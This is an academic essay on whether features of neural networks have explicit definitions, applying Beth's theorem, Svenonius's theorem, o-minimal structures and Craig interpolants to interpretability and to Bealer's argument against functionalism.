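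*Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011) notes that, by Beth's theorem, supervenience collapses into definability when the situations we compare are all the models of a theory. It suggests that supervenience without definability is compatible with the theorem if we compare only some of the models. First-order theories that contain arithmetic, for example, have non-standard models, which satisfy the same axioms as the ordinary numbers but contain extra objects. A property might supervene on others in every model we care about but not in these, and then Beth's theorem would not make it definable.

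Suppose a network repeats a computation at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, and T is present at step 0 and then alternates between absent and present. The base vocabulary contains only "step 0" and "next step". Exactly one T fits this description on the ordinary steps. But first-order axioms about step 0 and the next step also have models with an additional chain of steps, endless in both directions, that can't be reached by counting from 0. T can alternate along that chain in two ways, so T is not unique in these models, and the theory does not prove that T is equivalent to any first-order formula in this vocabulary.

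Bealer would still regard T as explicitly definable on the ordinary steps, because his hierarchy counts inductive definitions as explicit, and T can be defined inductively by starting at step 0 and repeatedly moving forward two steps. This answer relies on a separate argument about single interpretations, not on Beth's theorem.

### Definitions that allow several candidates

The premise about adequacy has also been disputed. In Halvorson's version of the argument, a theory gives functional definitions only if exactly one set of properties fits it in each model of its Ramsey sentence. Beth's theorem then applies directly. Holger Andreas (2020), in *Notes on Implicit Definitions and Truth-Value Semantics*, objects that this requirement is Lewis's and that neither Ramsey nor Carnap accepted it. Ramsey pointed out that a claim about theoretical entities and its denial could each be compatible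 with the theory and all the observations. Carnap's operator, which picks one candidate arbitrarily, would have no purpose if there were only one candidate.

Andreas's own semantics counts a claim as indeterminate if the candidates disagree about it. With the axioms fixed, the observable facts settle whether each claim is true, false or indeterminate, so the theoretical properties supervene on the observable ones. But the axioms need not single out one candidate, so Beth's theorem does not supply a definition. Van Fraassen replies that his sorting argument still works. On Andreas's semantics, too, a claim that supervenes is either true throughout a group or not true anywhere in it, so it is again equivalent to a disjunction of complete descriptions.

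Andreas has the stronger historical argument, but his version of functionalism allows a specification that doesn't identify a single feature, and interpretability researchers usually want one that does. In the earlier example with three activation states, the specification left two of them undecided. That may be the correct result, but a monitor would have nothing to report in those two states.

### Stronger logics

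Beth's theorem, as Bealer uses it, requires a first-order theory. In *Is Functionalism Inconsistent?*, Griffin (2024) looks at similar results for other logics and concludes that appeals to Beth's theorem must fail where logical consequence is not compact. The abstract that the Australasian Association of Philosophy (AAP, 2026) posted for his talk of 6 July 2026 repeats his other conclusions but not the one about compactness.

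Second-order logic, for example, is not compact. It can express "there are finitely many objects". If we add "there are at least two objects", "there are at least three objects", and so on without end, every finite selection of these sentences has a model, but the whole set has none. The compactness step in the proof of Beth's theorem therefore fails in second-order logic.

Yet explicit definitions are easier to get in second-order logic than in first-order logic. As van Benthem observes, if a second-order theory implicitly defines T, we can define T explicitly by quantifying over the terms we want to remove. For a single term, the result is the Ramsey constant. Van Benthem says that this trivialises Beth's theorem and that such a "reduction" seems harmless to opponents of reduction. The definition adds nothing to the specification of T we started with. Griffin's claim about compactness therefore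 can't mean that every kind of explicit definition disappears. It is more plausible if it means that such logics don't guarantee a first-order definition, which is what Bealer's argument needs.

A specification of a feature can easily become second-order. "Every direction other than v leaves the output unchanged" is first-order if the theory treats directions as objects. "No other function of the activations affects the output" is second-order because it quantifies over all functions, and Beth's theorem does not apply to a theory that contains that sentence. Anyone who applies Bealer's argument to a feature has to check that the specification is first-order when written out in full.

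Causal language raises a similar worry, and Bealer offers two replies. We can treat "it is causally necessary that p" as a first-order statement that applies the predicate "is causally necessary" to the proposition that p. Alternatively, we can add an operator for causal necessity, and logicians have proved versions of Beth's theorem for many logics with operators of this kind. Kit Fine showed that the theorem fails in quantified S5, a standard logic of necessity. Bealer doubts that S5 describes causality correctly, because its causal counterpart would let us infer from "everyone can lift their own weight" that "it must be that everyone can lift their own weight", which seems invalid.

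For neural networks, a simpler reply is that we know the function that takes any hidden state to an output, including states that no input produces. We can therefore express the effect of an intervention as an ordinary first-order statement about that function. For example, the claim that raising S by one while T stays fixed raises the output by one means that out(S + 1, T) = out(S, T) + 1 for all S and T, where out now takes the hidden coordinates.

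Vague qualifications are harder to handle. Grice thought that psychological laws need clauses such as "other things being equal". Bealer says that we cannot tell whether his results hold for such laws, because nobody has formalised their logic. He also suspects that the clauses bring mental terms back into the definition. Descriptions of features are often vague in the same way. For example, "this feature usually makes the model refuse" gives no conditions for a formula to satisfy until someone specifies which inputs it covers and how often the model refuses.

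Someone who wanted supervenience without definability could instead adopt a weaker logic for which Beth's theorem fails, such as one of certain relevant logics, which require a connection between premises and conclusions. Van Benthem objects that avoiding Beth's theorem is not, by itself, a reason to adopt a logic. He also points out that T would still depend on the base vocabulary, and the logic would only lack the means to express that dependence.

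### What counts as an explicit definition

Griffin's other objection, which appears in all three abstracts, is that Bealer's argument relies on an equivocation about definability. He concludes that, at best, the argument fails to challenge any view that functionalists hold.

The choice of vocabulary gives this objection some force. The formula out(x1, x2, 0) − out(0, 0, 0) defines the running total in terms of inputs and outputs, as its functional definition does. A functionalist can consistently give functional definitions in behavioural terms and deny that there are explicit definitions in neural terms, because Beth's theorem would give him a behavioural formula, whose existence he never denied. Bealer's argument refutes only people who hold both theses about the same vocabulary, as functionalists do by his definition. Bealer quotes Gilbert Harman's denial that "pure behavioral terms" could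 specify the dispositions that make up beliefs, which suggests that at least some functionalists did hold the thesis he attributes to them.

In interpretability, a role specified by inputs and outputs may therefore have an explicit definition without having one over the activations at a given layer. To get a definition over those activations from Beth's theorem, we have to show that they determine the feature, which they do not always do.

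Philosophers also disagree about whether length and unity matter. Bealer counts any first-order formula in O as an explicit definition, however long or disorderly. In van Fraassen's account, the philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that supervenience might amount to equivalence with a disjunction, but objected that the disjunction could be a jumble of unrelated cases. Fodor wanted a reduction to connect its terms by something like a law. Van Fraassen agrees that this stricter standard makes sense of supervenience without reduction. But he thinks the logical equivalence remains, and calls non-reductive physicalism "just the old familiar materialism with good PR".

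Van Benthem notes that a definition may be too unwieldy for people with limited time and memory to use. He suggests that a reduction constrains us only if we can "grasp and manipulate" the dependence it describes, and he recommends looking for limits on how complex the definitions need to be. That is also the practical question for features. For deception in a language model, Beth's theorem could guarantee a formula longer than the list of the model's weights. Such a formula would be an explicit definition in Bealer's sense, but it would not help anyone build a monitor for deception.

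Bealer could answer that he deliberately made his class of explicit definitions narrow, to give functionalists the best chance of being right that mental terms have none. But he restricted only the grammar of the definitions, not their length, so a functionalist who meant that mental terms have no short, unified physical definitions can accept his theorem and keep that view.

### Lists of alternative definitions

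Beth's theorem gives nothing if the specification allows two candidates. A related theorem by Lars Svenonius still gives something in many of these cases. It concerns symmetries, which are ways of rearranging the objects in a model that leave every base term holding of the same things as before. Suppose that, in every model of A, all such rearrangements also leave T unchanged. Then A proves a statement of the form

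T is equivalent to D1, or T is equivalent to D2, … or T is equivalent to Dn,

where each D is a first-order formula in the base vocabulary. Every model has its own definition of T from this list, but A may not determine which one is right.

Humberstone (1998), in *Note on Supervenience and Definability*, gives an example with three objects, a, b and c. The base predicate G1 holds of a and b, G2 holds of a and c, and the theory's only axiom is that either T is equivalent to G1 or T is equivalent to G2. The candidates for T are therefore {a, b} and {a, c}, as they were for the three activation states. Both candidates are compatible with the same interpretation of G1 and G2, so T has no single explicit definition, but G1 and G2 form a complete list of its possible definitions. In van Benthem's example, the only axiom is that T is equivalent either to some predicate L or to its negation. This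 is like knowing a feature's direction in activation space without knowing which end indicates that the feature is present.

The list is always finite, again by compactness. If no finite list of formulas were enough, there would be a model in which no formula defined T. This counts against the functionalist idea that T can have an open-ended variety of physical definitions. A first-order theory can require infinitely many definitions of T for different kinds of creature only if it also has a model in which T has no definition. The functionalist can reply that such a model may be non-standard and need not describe any possible creature.

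Humberstone connects these lists with a weaker kind of supervenience, which compares objects within one model rather than whole models. T supervenes on the base predicates in this sense if any two objects that agree on those predicates also agree on T. For predicates that apply to one object at a time, he proves that this holds exactly when T has a finite list of definitions. With a single base predicate G, all objects that have G must agree on T, and so must all objects that lack G. T is therefore equivalent to G, to its negation, to a predicate true of everything, or to one true of nothing. With three base predicates there are eight combinations, and T may hold or fail in each, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible definitions.

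In a neural network, the objects are runs and the base predicates might describe which neurons are active. Finding that runs of one network with the same activations always have the same label is evidence for this weaker kind of supervenience. The finding supports a definition of the label for that network, but the same formula may fail in another.

We can sometimes turn a list back into a single definition by stating when each item applies, a conditional form that Humberstone describes. The two networks that add three numbers are an example. The original network's output always equals h1, and the rewritten network's output always equals h1 + h2. If the base vocabulary includes the output as well as the activations, we can therefore define the running total, S, for both networks. S is (h1 + h2)/2 if the output equals h1 on every run, and h1 if the output equals h1 + h2 on every run.

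## Finite, infinite and continuous activation spaces

Beth's theorem concerns all the models of a theory. A trained network with fixed weights is a single structure, and a monitor for it needs only a formula that works in that structure. If the structure is finite, as the activation space of any network on a digital computer is, such a formula exists whenever exactly one feature satisfies the specification. But researchers usually treat activations as real numbers, and then exactly one feature may satisfy a specification even though no formula explicitly defines that feature.

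### One structure or every model

Bealer's argument requires definitions to be provably adequate, and therefore correct in every model of the theory. He also considers a weaker standard, material adequacy, which a definition meets if it holds of the same things as the term in one particular interpretation. For the running total, the definition (h1 + h2)/2 is materially adequate in the original network but not provably adequate relative to a theory that also covers the rewritten network.

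If the activations determine a feature in one network, some function maps the activations to the feature's value, because we can pair each activation vector with its value. Van Benthem points out that we can always find such a function "ad-hoc, locally", whereas Beth's theorem supplies a formula that defines the function across models. He sees the same difference in Richard Montague's work on determinism in physics. A theory is deterministic if the present state of a system allows only one state at each later time, but for practical purposes physicists also want a general formula for calculating that state.

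Does Bealer's argument against functionalism survive if we ask only for material adequacy? In its simplest form it does not. Take the natural numbers, with zero and "next" as the base vocabulary, and specify addition by two conditions:

x + 0 = x

x + next(y) = next(x + y)

These conditions determine every sum. For example, 3 + 2 is next(3 + 1), which is next(next(3 + 0)), or 5. Only one relation on the natural numbers satisfies the conditions, so the Ramsey constant for addition is a materially adequate functional definition. But no first-order formula in zero and "next" defines addition. Any such formula about a single number x is equivalent to one without quantifiers, which can only compare x with particular numbers, as in "x is 0 or x is 4" or "x is not 7". It therefore holds of finitely many numbers or of all but finitely many. If a formula defined addition, then "x = y + y for some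 y" would define the even numbers, which is impossible because infinitely many numbers are even and infinitely many are odd.

This helps functionalists less than it might seem to, because Bealer also counts inductive definitions as explicit, and the two conditions amount to an inductive definition of addition. He therefore asks whether, in a single structure, a functional definition always comes with an explicit definition somewhere in his hierarchy. He answers no, citing an example from the logician Yiannis Moschovakis about well-foundedness, the property of having no endless descending chain. In certain infinite structures, a first-order formula defines this property implicitly, but no definition at any level of the hierarchy defines it explicitly.

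The two kinds of definition agree again if the domain is countable and the base vocabulary explicitly defines some way of ordering its objects as first, second, third and so on. If exactly one candidate satisfies a first-order specification, the Ramsey and Carnap constants coincide, so the term has one definition that begins "there is a relation" and another that begins "for every relation". The Souslin–Kleene theorem, which Bealer describes as an analogue of Beth's, shows that we can build such a term in stages from computable relations by taking unions and intersections. This construction yields an explicit definition in his sense. Bealer states the result for every second-order definition, which is too strong, because formulas that alternate between "every relation" and "some relation" can define sets that no finite series of inductive definitions can produce. But the narrower result is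 enough for specifications with a single solution.

To apply this to psychology, Bealer has to argue that psychology needs only a countable domain. Every creature with a mind has a place in one universal family tree, and we can identify what creatures believe and desire with sentences in a mental language, as most functionalists did. It is easier to show that a language model needs only a countable domain, because its inputs are finite strings of text, which we can order by length and then alphabetically, and its activations are numbers of limited precision.

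In any infinite structure, however, most relations have no definition of either kind. A definition is a finite string of symbols, so there are only countably many, but an infinite domain has uncountably many subsets. Bealer concludes that the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that a functional definition exists.

### The finite case

Suppose a structure has finitely many objects and finitely many base relations, and exactly one set F of its objects satisfies a specification. Then a first-order formula in the base vocabulary defines F. The proof uses symmetries, which are rearrangements of the objects that leave every base relation unchanged.

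1. Every symmetry takes F to itself. If a symmetry takes F to some set F′, then F′ stands in exactly the same relation to the base vocabulary as F does, so F′ also satisfies the specification. Only F satisfies it, so F′ = F.
2. List the objects as a1, …, an. Let D(x1, …, xn) be the formula that states that x1, …, xn are all different, that there are no other objects, and that the base relations hold among them exactly as they do among a1, …, an. Then D is true of b1, …, bn exactly when taking each ai to bi is a symmetry.
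3. For each ai, the formula "there are x1, …, xn such that D(x1, …, xn) and x = xi" holds of exactly those objects to which some symmetry takes ai.
4. Join these formulas with "or", using one for each ai in F. The result holds of everything in F, because leaving all the objects where they are is a symmetry. It holds of nothing else, because no symmetry takes an object in F to one outside it.

For example, a layer of two neurons, each either on or off, has four states, which are the objects. Suppose the base vocabulary contains only the relation "differs in one neuron" and the predicate "output is 1", which is true only of the state (1, 1). Exchanging the two neurons is a symmetry that swaps (0, 1) with (1, 0). Any specification that fits {(0, 1)} therefore also fits {(1, 0)}, so no specification can pick out either set alone. A specification can pick out {(0, 0)}, which is defined by the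 formula "the output is not 1 in x, and x does not differ in one neuron from any state where the output is 1".

The argument also works in some infinite structures. *Definable isomorphism problem* (2018) states the theorem behind the third step for countable structures. If the symmetries sort the objects, the pairs, the triples and so on into finitely many classes each, then every class has its own first-order formula. The fractions with their usual order are an example. Symmetries can take any fraction to any other, and pairs fall into three classes, depending on whether the first member is less than, equal to or greater than the second. *A Complexity Dichotomy for Temporal Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2024) states that in such structures a relation is first-order definable if and only if every symmetry preserves it. The theorem does not cover the natural numbers with zero and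 "next", because their only symmetry leaves every number in place, so there are infinitely many classes of one number each.

The proof assumes only that if the specification holds in a structure, it also holds in any exact copy. It therefore covers second-order specifications such as "no other function of the activations affects the output", to which Beth's theorem does not apply. The two standards of adequacy also become equivalent once we add to the theory the sentence that some x1, …, xn satisfy D. Every model of the enlarged theory then has a copy of the same base structure, so a definition that is correct in one model is correct in all.

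The residual stream of GPT-2 small, for example, has 768 dimensions. At 32 bits per number, an activation vector takes up 768 × 32 = 24,576 bits, so a layer has at most 2^24,576 states. Because the number of states is finite, a feature of the layer has an explicit definition if a specification leaves exactly one candidate for it.

This guarantee is weak. If the base vocabulary can name every 32-bit value at every position in the vector, no symmetry moves any state, and every set of states has a formula, even one chosen at random. The existence of a formula is therefore no evidence that a set is a feature. The formula from the proof is in effect a lookup table, which for most sets would be too long to write out. And if a specification fits several candidates, the finiteness of the space does not narrow them down.

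### Sequences of any length

The proof treats each structure separately, so the formula may change as the structure grows. This matters for features of positions in a text, because a language model has to handle texts of many lengths. Suppose the objects are the positions 1 to n, the base vocabulary contains only their order, <, and the specification of T has two conditions:

the first position has T;

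of any two neighbouring positions, exactly one has T.

On a sequence of any finite length, T must hold of exactly the odd positions. If the sequence has at most six positions, we can define T(x) as "zero, two or four positions come before x". A sequence of seven positions also needs the case where six positions come before x, and no single first-order formula in < works for every finite length.

To see why, consider an infinite order in three parts:

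1, 2, 3, … then … c − 1, c, c + 1, … then … third-last, second-last, last.

The middle part is endless in both directions. Any first-order sentence about < that is true in all finite sequences is also true in this order. For instance, there is a first position and a last one, and every position except the last has a next one. Suppose that a formula φ(x) picked out the odd positions in every finite sequence. The sentence "of any two neighbours, φ is true of exactly one" would then be true in every finite sequence, and so in the infinite order. But shifting the middle part by one place is a symmetry of the order, and symmetries preserve the truth value of every formula. So φ would be true of both or neither of the neighbouring positions c and c + 1 in the middle part, which is a contradiction.

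This is consistent with Beth's theorem for the same reason as in the earlier example of a feature that alternates from step to step. T can alternate along the middle part in two ways, so the specification does not implicitly define it in all models. According to *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (2025), Beth's theorem means that Padoa's method is complete: whenever a first-order theory does not define a relation, some pair of structures shows this. No pair of finite sequences can show it for the odd positions, so the structures in the pair must be infinite.

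Beth's theorem is false if we allow only finite structures. According to *Logic for Unambiguous Context-Free Languages* (2016), this failure led the computer scientist Phokion Kolaitis to define a logic of implicitly defined queries. In that logic, roughly, a first-order specification counts as a definition if, on each finite structure, exactly one relation satisfies it. This is close to accepting functional definitions as they stand, and over finite sequences it can define relations that first-order logic cannot.

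A functionalist could therefore say that odd positions have a functional definition but no first-order definition in the same vocabulary, which Bealer thought nobody could consistently say of beliefs. Bealer would again reply that they have an inductive definition. Adding addition to the vocabulary also makes a first-order definition possible, since x is odd if x = y + y + 1 for some y, where y may be zero. Many transformers receive more information about position than order alone. If a model adds a separate code for each position to its activations, a formula over those activations may be able to pick out the odd positions. If a model has a fixed maximum length, a finite list of cases is enough to define them.

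### Real-valued activations

Most of the formulas in interpretability treat activations as real numbers, and there are too many real numbers for any list. Let the base vocabulary contain addition, multiplication and order on the real numbers, and specify a function E by three conditions:

E is increasing;

E(x + y) = E(x)E(y) for all x and y;

E(1) = 2.

The only function that satisfies these conditions is E(x) = 2^x. Since E(½)E(½) = E(1) = 2, and E(½) is not negative because it is the square of E(¼), E(½) must be √2. Similar steps determine the value of E at every fraction. Because E is increasing, its values at the fractions determine its value at every other number.

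Yet no first-order formula in this vocabulary defines E. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, every such formula is equivalent to a combination of polynomial equations and strict inequalities. Strict inequalities alone would define a region with some area, so a definition of the curve y = 2^x would have to include equations. Some nonzero polynomial P(x, y) would then be zero at every point of the curve. Suppose we arrange P by powers of y, substitute y = 2^x, and divide by the highest power of 2^x. As x grows, 2^x outgrows every polynomial in x, so every term except the leading coefficient shrinks towards zero. Since the terms sum to zero, the leading coefficient must shrink towards zero too. But it is a nonzero polynomial in x alone, and no such polynomial shrinks towards zero as x grows.

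The set of integers has the same problem. It is the only set of real numbers that contains 0, contains x + 1 if and only if it contains x, and contains nothing strictly between 0 and 1. But no formula defines it, because polynomial equations and inequalities in one variable can pick out only finitely many points and intervals, and the integers are infinitely many separate points.

Beth's theorem does not apply here either, because the theory of the real numbers also has non-standard models. Some contain a number w that is greater than 1, 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. In such a model, we can extend the ordinary integers with either w and every number a whole number of steps from it, or w + ½ and every number a whole number of steps from that. Both resulting sets satisfy the three conditions.

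Two changes bring the problem closer to a real network. We can restrict the activations to a bounded region, or we can add the exponential function exp to the vocabulary, since transformers use it to compute attention weights. Each change removes only one of the failures:

| Setting | Formula for 2^x | Formula for the integers |
|---|---|---|
| All real numbers, with +, × and < | none | none |
| A bounded region, with +, × and < | none that is exact | a finite list |
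| All real numbers, with exp as well | exp(cx), where exp(c) = 2 | none |

There are 201 integers from −100 to 100, and we can define each of them from 1 by addition and subtraction, then join the definitions with "or". Restricting 2^x to an interval does not give it an exact formula, because a polynomial P(x, 2^x) that is zero throughout an interval is zero everywhere. But a simple approximation may be good enough. For x between 0 and 1, the quadratic 1 + (2x + x²)/3 differs from 2^x by less than 0.006.

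An approximation can still cause a monitor to make errors near a threshold. Suppose a feature is present when 2^h is above 1.5, where h is an activation between 0 and 1. The exact function reaches 1.5 at about h = 0.585, but the quadratic reaches it at about h = 0.581. Between these values, a monitor that used the quadratic would report the feature as present when it is absent.

### O-minimal structures

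The integers remain undefinable after we add the exponential because the enlarged vocabulary is still "tame", or o-minimal. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity* (Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to neural networks. It starts from a collection of definable sets of real numbers, pairs, triples and so on, which includes every set given by polynomial equations and inequalities. The collection is closed under "and", "or" and "not", under combining sets into sets of longer lists, and under projection, which drops one coordinate and corresponds to "there is a number such that". It is an o-minimal structure if every definable set of single numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals.

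The real numbers with addition, multiplication and order form an o-minimal structure, by Tarski's theorem. In 1996 Alex Wilkie proved that adding the exponential function preserves o-minimality. A function is definable if its graph is a definable set, and a composition of definable functions is definable.

Kratsios and colleagues define the parts of modern networks one at a time. ReLU is defined by two cases, y = 0 for negative x and y = x otherwise. Normalisation layers use square roots, and y is the square root of z if y ≥ 0 and y² = z. Attention uses sums, products, division and the exponential. Composing these definitions layer by layer gives a definition of the whole network. The result covers multilayer perceptrons (networks of plain layers like those described at the start), convolutional networks and transformers. Kratsios and colleagues also treat the weights as variables, so one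 formula describes every network with a given architecture, and substituting the trained weights gives the formula for a particular network.

The architecture must have a fixed size and, for a transformer, a fixed sequence length. A recurrent network, which applies the same step repeatedly, is covered only up to a fixed number of steps. Position codes made from sines and cosines are covered only on a bounded range or a finite set of positions. The sine function on all real numbers is zero at infinitely many separate points, so it cannot belong to an o-minimal structure.

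Kratsios and colleagues wanted to show that, with enough training examples, a network's average error on those examples reliably indicates its error on new ones. Their result also has consequences for features, although they do not discuss these consequences. If a component of a standard network computes a feature, we can define the feature explicitly in terms of the network's inputs by writing out the calculation that leads to that component. We can also define it in terms of an earlier layer's activations, as long as the calculation passes entirely through that layer.

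A component also cannot switch a feature on and off infinitely often as its input moves along a line. Kratsios and colleagues prove that each architecture has a number K such that, whatever the weights, the inputs for which a numerical output is at most zero form at most K connected regions. Suppose a network takes a single number x, passes it through one layer of 100 ReLU neurons and outputs a weighted sum. The graph of the output has at most 101 straight pieces, so it can cross a threshold at most 101 times. No choice of weights therefore lets this network compute, for every real x, whether the whole-number part of x is odd. If a specification picks out that property, no component of a standard network can compute the specified feature exactly on an unbounded space.

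A uniquely specified feature can lack a formula even in an o-minimal structure. For example, the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order are o-minimal, but 2^x is uniquely specified and undefinable there. O-minimality also allows networks to approximate complicated functions. In *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) consider definable classes of networks that can run computations in parallel. They prove that such a class can approximate every continuous function on a bounded cube to any accuracy if and only if it includes a non-affine operation, meaning one that is not just a weighted sum plus a constant. One function they use to illustrate complexity contains the term sin(500x), which changes sign 159 times between 0 and 1. A large enough network can follow all of these changes closely, since o-minimality rules out infinitely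 many changes but allows any finite number.

### Choosing an idealisation

Bealer wrote that in psychology "continuity is a convenience, not a necessity", because a theory with small enough units could describe apparently continuous processes as discrete. This was a conjecture about minds, but it is true of a network on a digital computer, since every activation has one of finitely many values. The finite description is therefore the accurate one, and it is enough to decide whether a uniquely specified feature of one trained network has an explicit definition.

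But the finite description does little to help us find that definition. Arithmetic on 32-bit numbers does not obey all the usual laws. In the standard 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, while adding 2 once gives 16,777,218. To show that the repaired specification leaves only one running total, the proof moved terms from one side of an equation to the other, which is not always valid in this arithmetic. Even the formula (h1 + h2)/2 may give a slightly wrong answer for large values.

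Treating the activations as real numbers gives short formulas that people can derive and understand, but it introduces small errors. It also distinguishes between features that the finite description treats alike. In the finite description every set of states has a formula, so "the whole-number part of h1 is odd" is as definable as "h1 is above 4". Over the real numbers, only the threshold is definable. It is also the only one of the two that a ReLU network can compute for activations of every size, up to a small error at the boundary.

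A single network's activation space is usually best idealised as a bounded region of real numbers, large enough to include the activations that occur in use and those that interventions produce. The vocabulary should include the exponential if the network uses it. Any formula found this way still needs testing in the network's actual arithmetic, especially near thresholds. The infinite examples matter more when a researcher wants one definition for texts of every length or models of every size. A specification can then leave only one candidate in every finite case, as it does for odd positions, even when no single first-order formula covers them all.

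## The language and length of an explicit definition

As a last resort, we can always define a feature of one trained network on a digital computer with a lookup table that gives the feature's value in each of the network's activation states. But even a layer of 20 neurons that are each either on or off has 2^20 = 1,048,576 states, and we have to know the feature's value in a state before we can fill in its row.

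A causal role yields another definition that is always available. Suppose we want to define the states of a layer that lead a language model to write "Sorry" as its next word. The remaining layers compute a known function g of that layer's activations h, so the formula "g(h) is 'Sorry'" defines those states exactly. This formula restates the causal role in terms of weights and arithmetic. A monitor that used it would have to run the remaining layers, so it would have no advantage over reading the model's output.

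A useful definition has to be shorter than the table and simpler than the rest of the network. It should also give the feature's value in states that nobody has examined, and let a reader work out what would change that value. The unrestricted alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues studied can fail all of these requirements, because the map itself may be a lookup table.

Definitions by cases lie between a table and a general rule. Suppose a bank's network flags payments that are both large and foreign. We could describe the relevant layer with two quantities (size and destination), with four kinds of payment, or with a list of every payment seen so far. If the network treats all payments of one kind alike, the four cases let us test a few payments of each kind instead of all of them, even if the network has no separate feature for each kind. But the cases are more likely than the two quantities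 to mislead us about a payment of borderline size.

### Candidate languages

The length of a definition depends on the language we write it in. Suppose each of 20 neurons has the value 1 or 0, and a feature is present when an odd number of them have the value 1.

| Language | Definition | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Table | every state with its value | 1,048,576 rows |
| One direction with a threshold | none | – |
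| Thresholds on single neurons, joined by "and" and "or" | one case for each state with odd s | 524,288 cases |
| Linear inequalities, joined by "and" and "or" | s = 1, or s = 3, … or s = 19 | 10 cases |
| Program | start at 0 and switch between 0 and 1 for each neuron that is on | a few lines |
| Closed-form equation | (1 − cos(πs))/2 = 1 | one line |
| English | "an odd number of neurons are on" | one sentence |

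The two-neuron case shows why no single direction can define the feature. Suppose the feature is present exactly when w1h1 + w2h2 > t. It is absent at (0, 0), so t is at least 0. It is present at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w1 and w2 are both greater than t. Their sum is then greater than t, so the formula also holds at (1, 1), where the feature is absent. Thresholds on single neurons can define the feature, but each case has to fix all 20 neurons, because changing any neuron left free would make s even.

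The main argument for defining a feature by a direction and a threshold is that a ReLU neuron in the next layer can detect the feature in one step. These definitions also all have the same length within a model, which in GPT-2 small is 768 weights and a threshold. A random direction has an equally short definition, so shortness is no evidence that a direction matters.

Linear inequalities can describe exactly which inputs make a ReLU network's output pass a threshold. If we fix which neurons are active, every activation is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so any threshold on the output is a linear inequality. We can therefore define a feature given by such a threshold by listing the possible patterns of active neurons and the inequalities for each. But n neurons have up to 2^n patterns, so the list may be too long for anyone to read.

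A program can use loops and intermediate variables, which suits features that make sense only as part of a procedure. Suppose a network repeats some operation and one feature counts the repetitions. The count may correspond to nothing in the input or output, so a researcher who looks at the inputs that most strongly activate the feature will see no pattern. The researcher can tell what the feature is only from its use in the procedure. Such features are a good objection to labelling features one at a time, as researchers often do with sparse autoencoders. They don't rule out explicit definitions, because the count may still be a simple function of the activations. But we may have to find the definitions of several variables together, as functionalists did for belief and desire.

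A more serious problem is that there may be no such feature to define. A chess network might always move its knights legally because of many separate circuits, none of which represents the rule for knights. The description "the feature that makes it move knights legally" would then refer to at least a large part of the network. Programs also have the practical drawback that no general method can find the shortest one for a given table.

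We can do algebra with a closed-form equation, and so predict what an intervention will do before we try it. But an equation that fits on one line may contain a matrix with millions of entries. An English description such as "the text mentions a dog" is easy to read but leaves unclear whether a wolf or a hot dog counts. It can also apply to many models, while a formula over one model's neurons applies only to that model. An English description becomes an explicit definition only when someone replaces it with a formula, which may be much longer.

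### How long a definition may have to be

Beth's theorem guarantees an explicit definition for any term that a first-order specification fixes uniquely, but it does not limit the definition's length. Harvey Friedman proved in 1976 that no computable function of the specification's length bounds the length of the definition. If we know that a specification fixes a term uniquely, we can find a definition by searching through all possible proofs until one proves a definition correct, but we can't calculate in advance how far we will have to search.

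Friedman's theorem is about specifications in general. For a single finite network, the table limits how long an explicit definition needs to be, though the limit is enormous. Propositional logic has a similar limit. An interpolant (the intermediate formula in Craig's theorem) mentions only the letters that the two statements share, so with n shared letters, a table of 2^n rows is always enough. Nobody knows whether a much shorter interpolant always exists, but there is good reason to doubt it.

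Let N be the product of two primes, written in binary, and let T mean that the third digit of the smaller prime is 1. A specification of T can be short because it only has to state that two numbers are prime, that they multiply to N, and that T is true exactly when the third digit of the smaller one is 1. This determines T because N has only one factorisation into primes. An explicit definition has to express T using only N's digits. Anyone with short formulas of this kind for every digit of the smaller prime could factor large numbers quickly and break some widely used encryption. Most cryptographers expect that no such formulas exist, but nobody has proved it.

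A short description of a feature's causal role therefore does not guarantee a short formula for the feature. We are more likely to get a short definition if we already have a short proof. Given a proof in resolution, a standard proof system for propositional logic, a computer can build an interpolant roughly proportional in size to the proof, as long as we allow intermediate results in the interpolant to be named and reused.

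### Interpolants over a hidden layer

To get a formula over a hidden layer by interpolation, we cut the network at that layer. One statement describes the input and the layers before the cut, and the other describes what follows in the later layers from the activations at the cut. The two statements share only these activations, so an interpolant can contain nothing else from the network.

In the running-total network, the input (3, 5, 9) produces the hidden state (17, −1). Suppose we want to explain why the output is above 10. Two possible interpolants are:

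h1 = 17 and h2 = −1

h1 > 10

The first is the strongest interpolant and is one row of a lookup table. The second is the weakest and is the rest of the network written as a formula, since the output equals h1. Other interpolants, such as h1 > 12, lie between these two trivial definitions in strength. In a deep network, both trivial definitions may be very long, and an interpolant between them may be much shorter.

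An interpolant explains an output but need not define a feature. It defines one only if the strongest and weakest interpolants coincide, as they do in the proof of Beth's theorem.

McMillan (2020), in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, adapted the idea to statistics. His premise A is that the network receives a certain input, and his conclusion B is its prediction. He looked for a formula I over a hidden layer such that

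P(I | A) ≥ α and P(B | I) ≥ α.

The input must make I probable, and I must make the prediction probable. To combine these conditions into a statement about A and B, we have to assume that the input gives no further information about the prediction once we know that I holds. He calls the method naive because of this assumption.

Each of McMillan's formulas is a list of thresholds on single units, and all the thresholds must hold. To build a formula, he computes a suitable threshold for every unit and keeps the one that predicts the conclusion most reliably. He then discards the data that fail this threshold and searches for another, repeating until the formula reaches the target reliability. He tested the method on a layer of 4,732 units, using 20,000 training images, in a network that classified handwritten digits with 98.2% accuracy.

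For ten images that the network classified as 7, the formulas contained 3.2 thresholds on average. When a formula held, the network classified the image as 7 in 98.2% of cases, but each formula held for only 12.3% of the images that the network classified as 7. The formulas are short because each one covers only some of the ways to write a 7. To cover the rest, we would need a longer list of cases, and McMillan notes that requiring wider coverage makes the formulas more complex. If coverage is very narrow, the method fits a few training images and predicts new ones less reliably.

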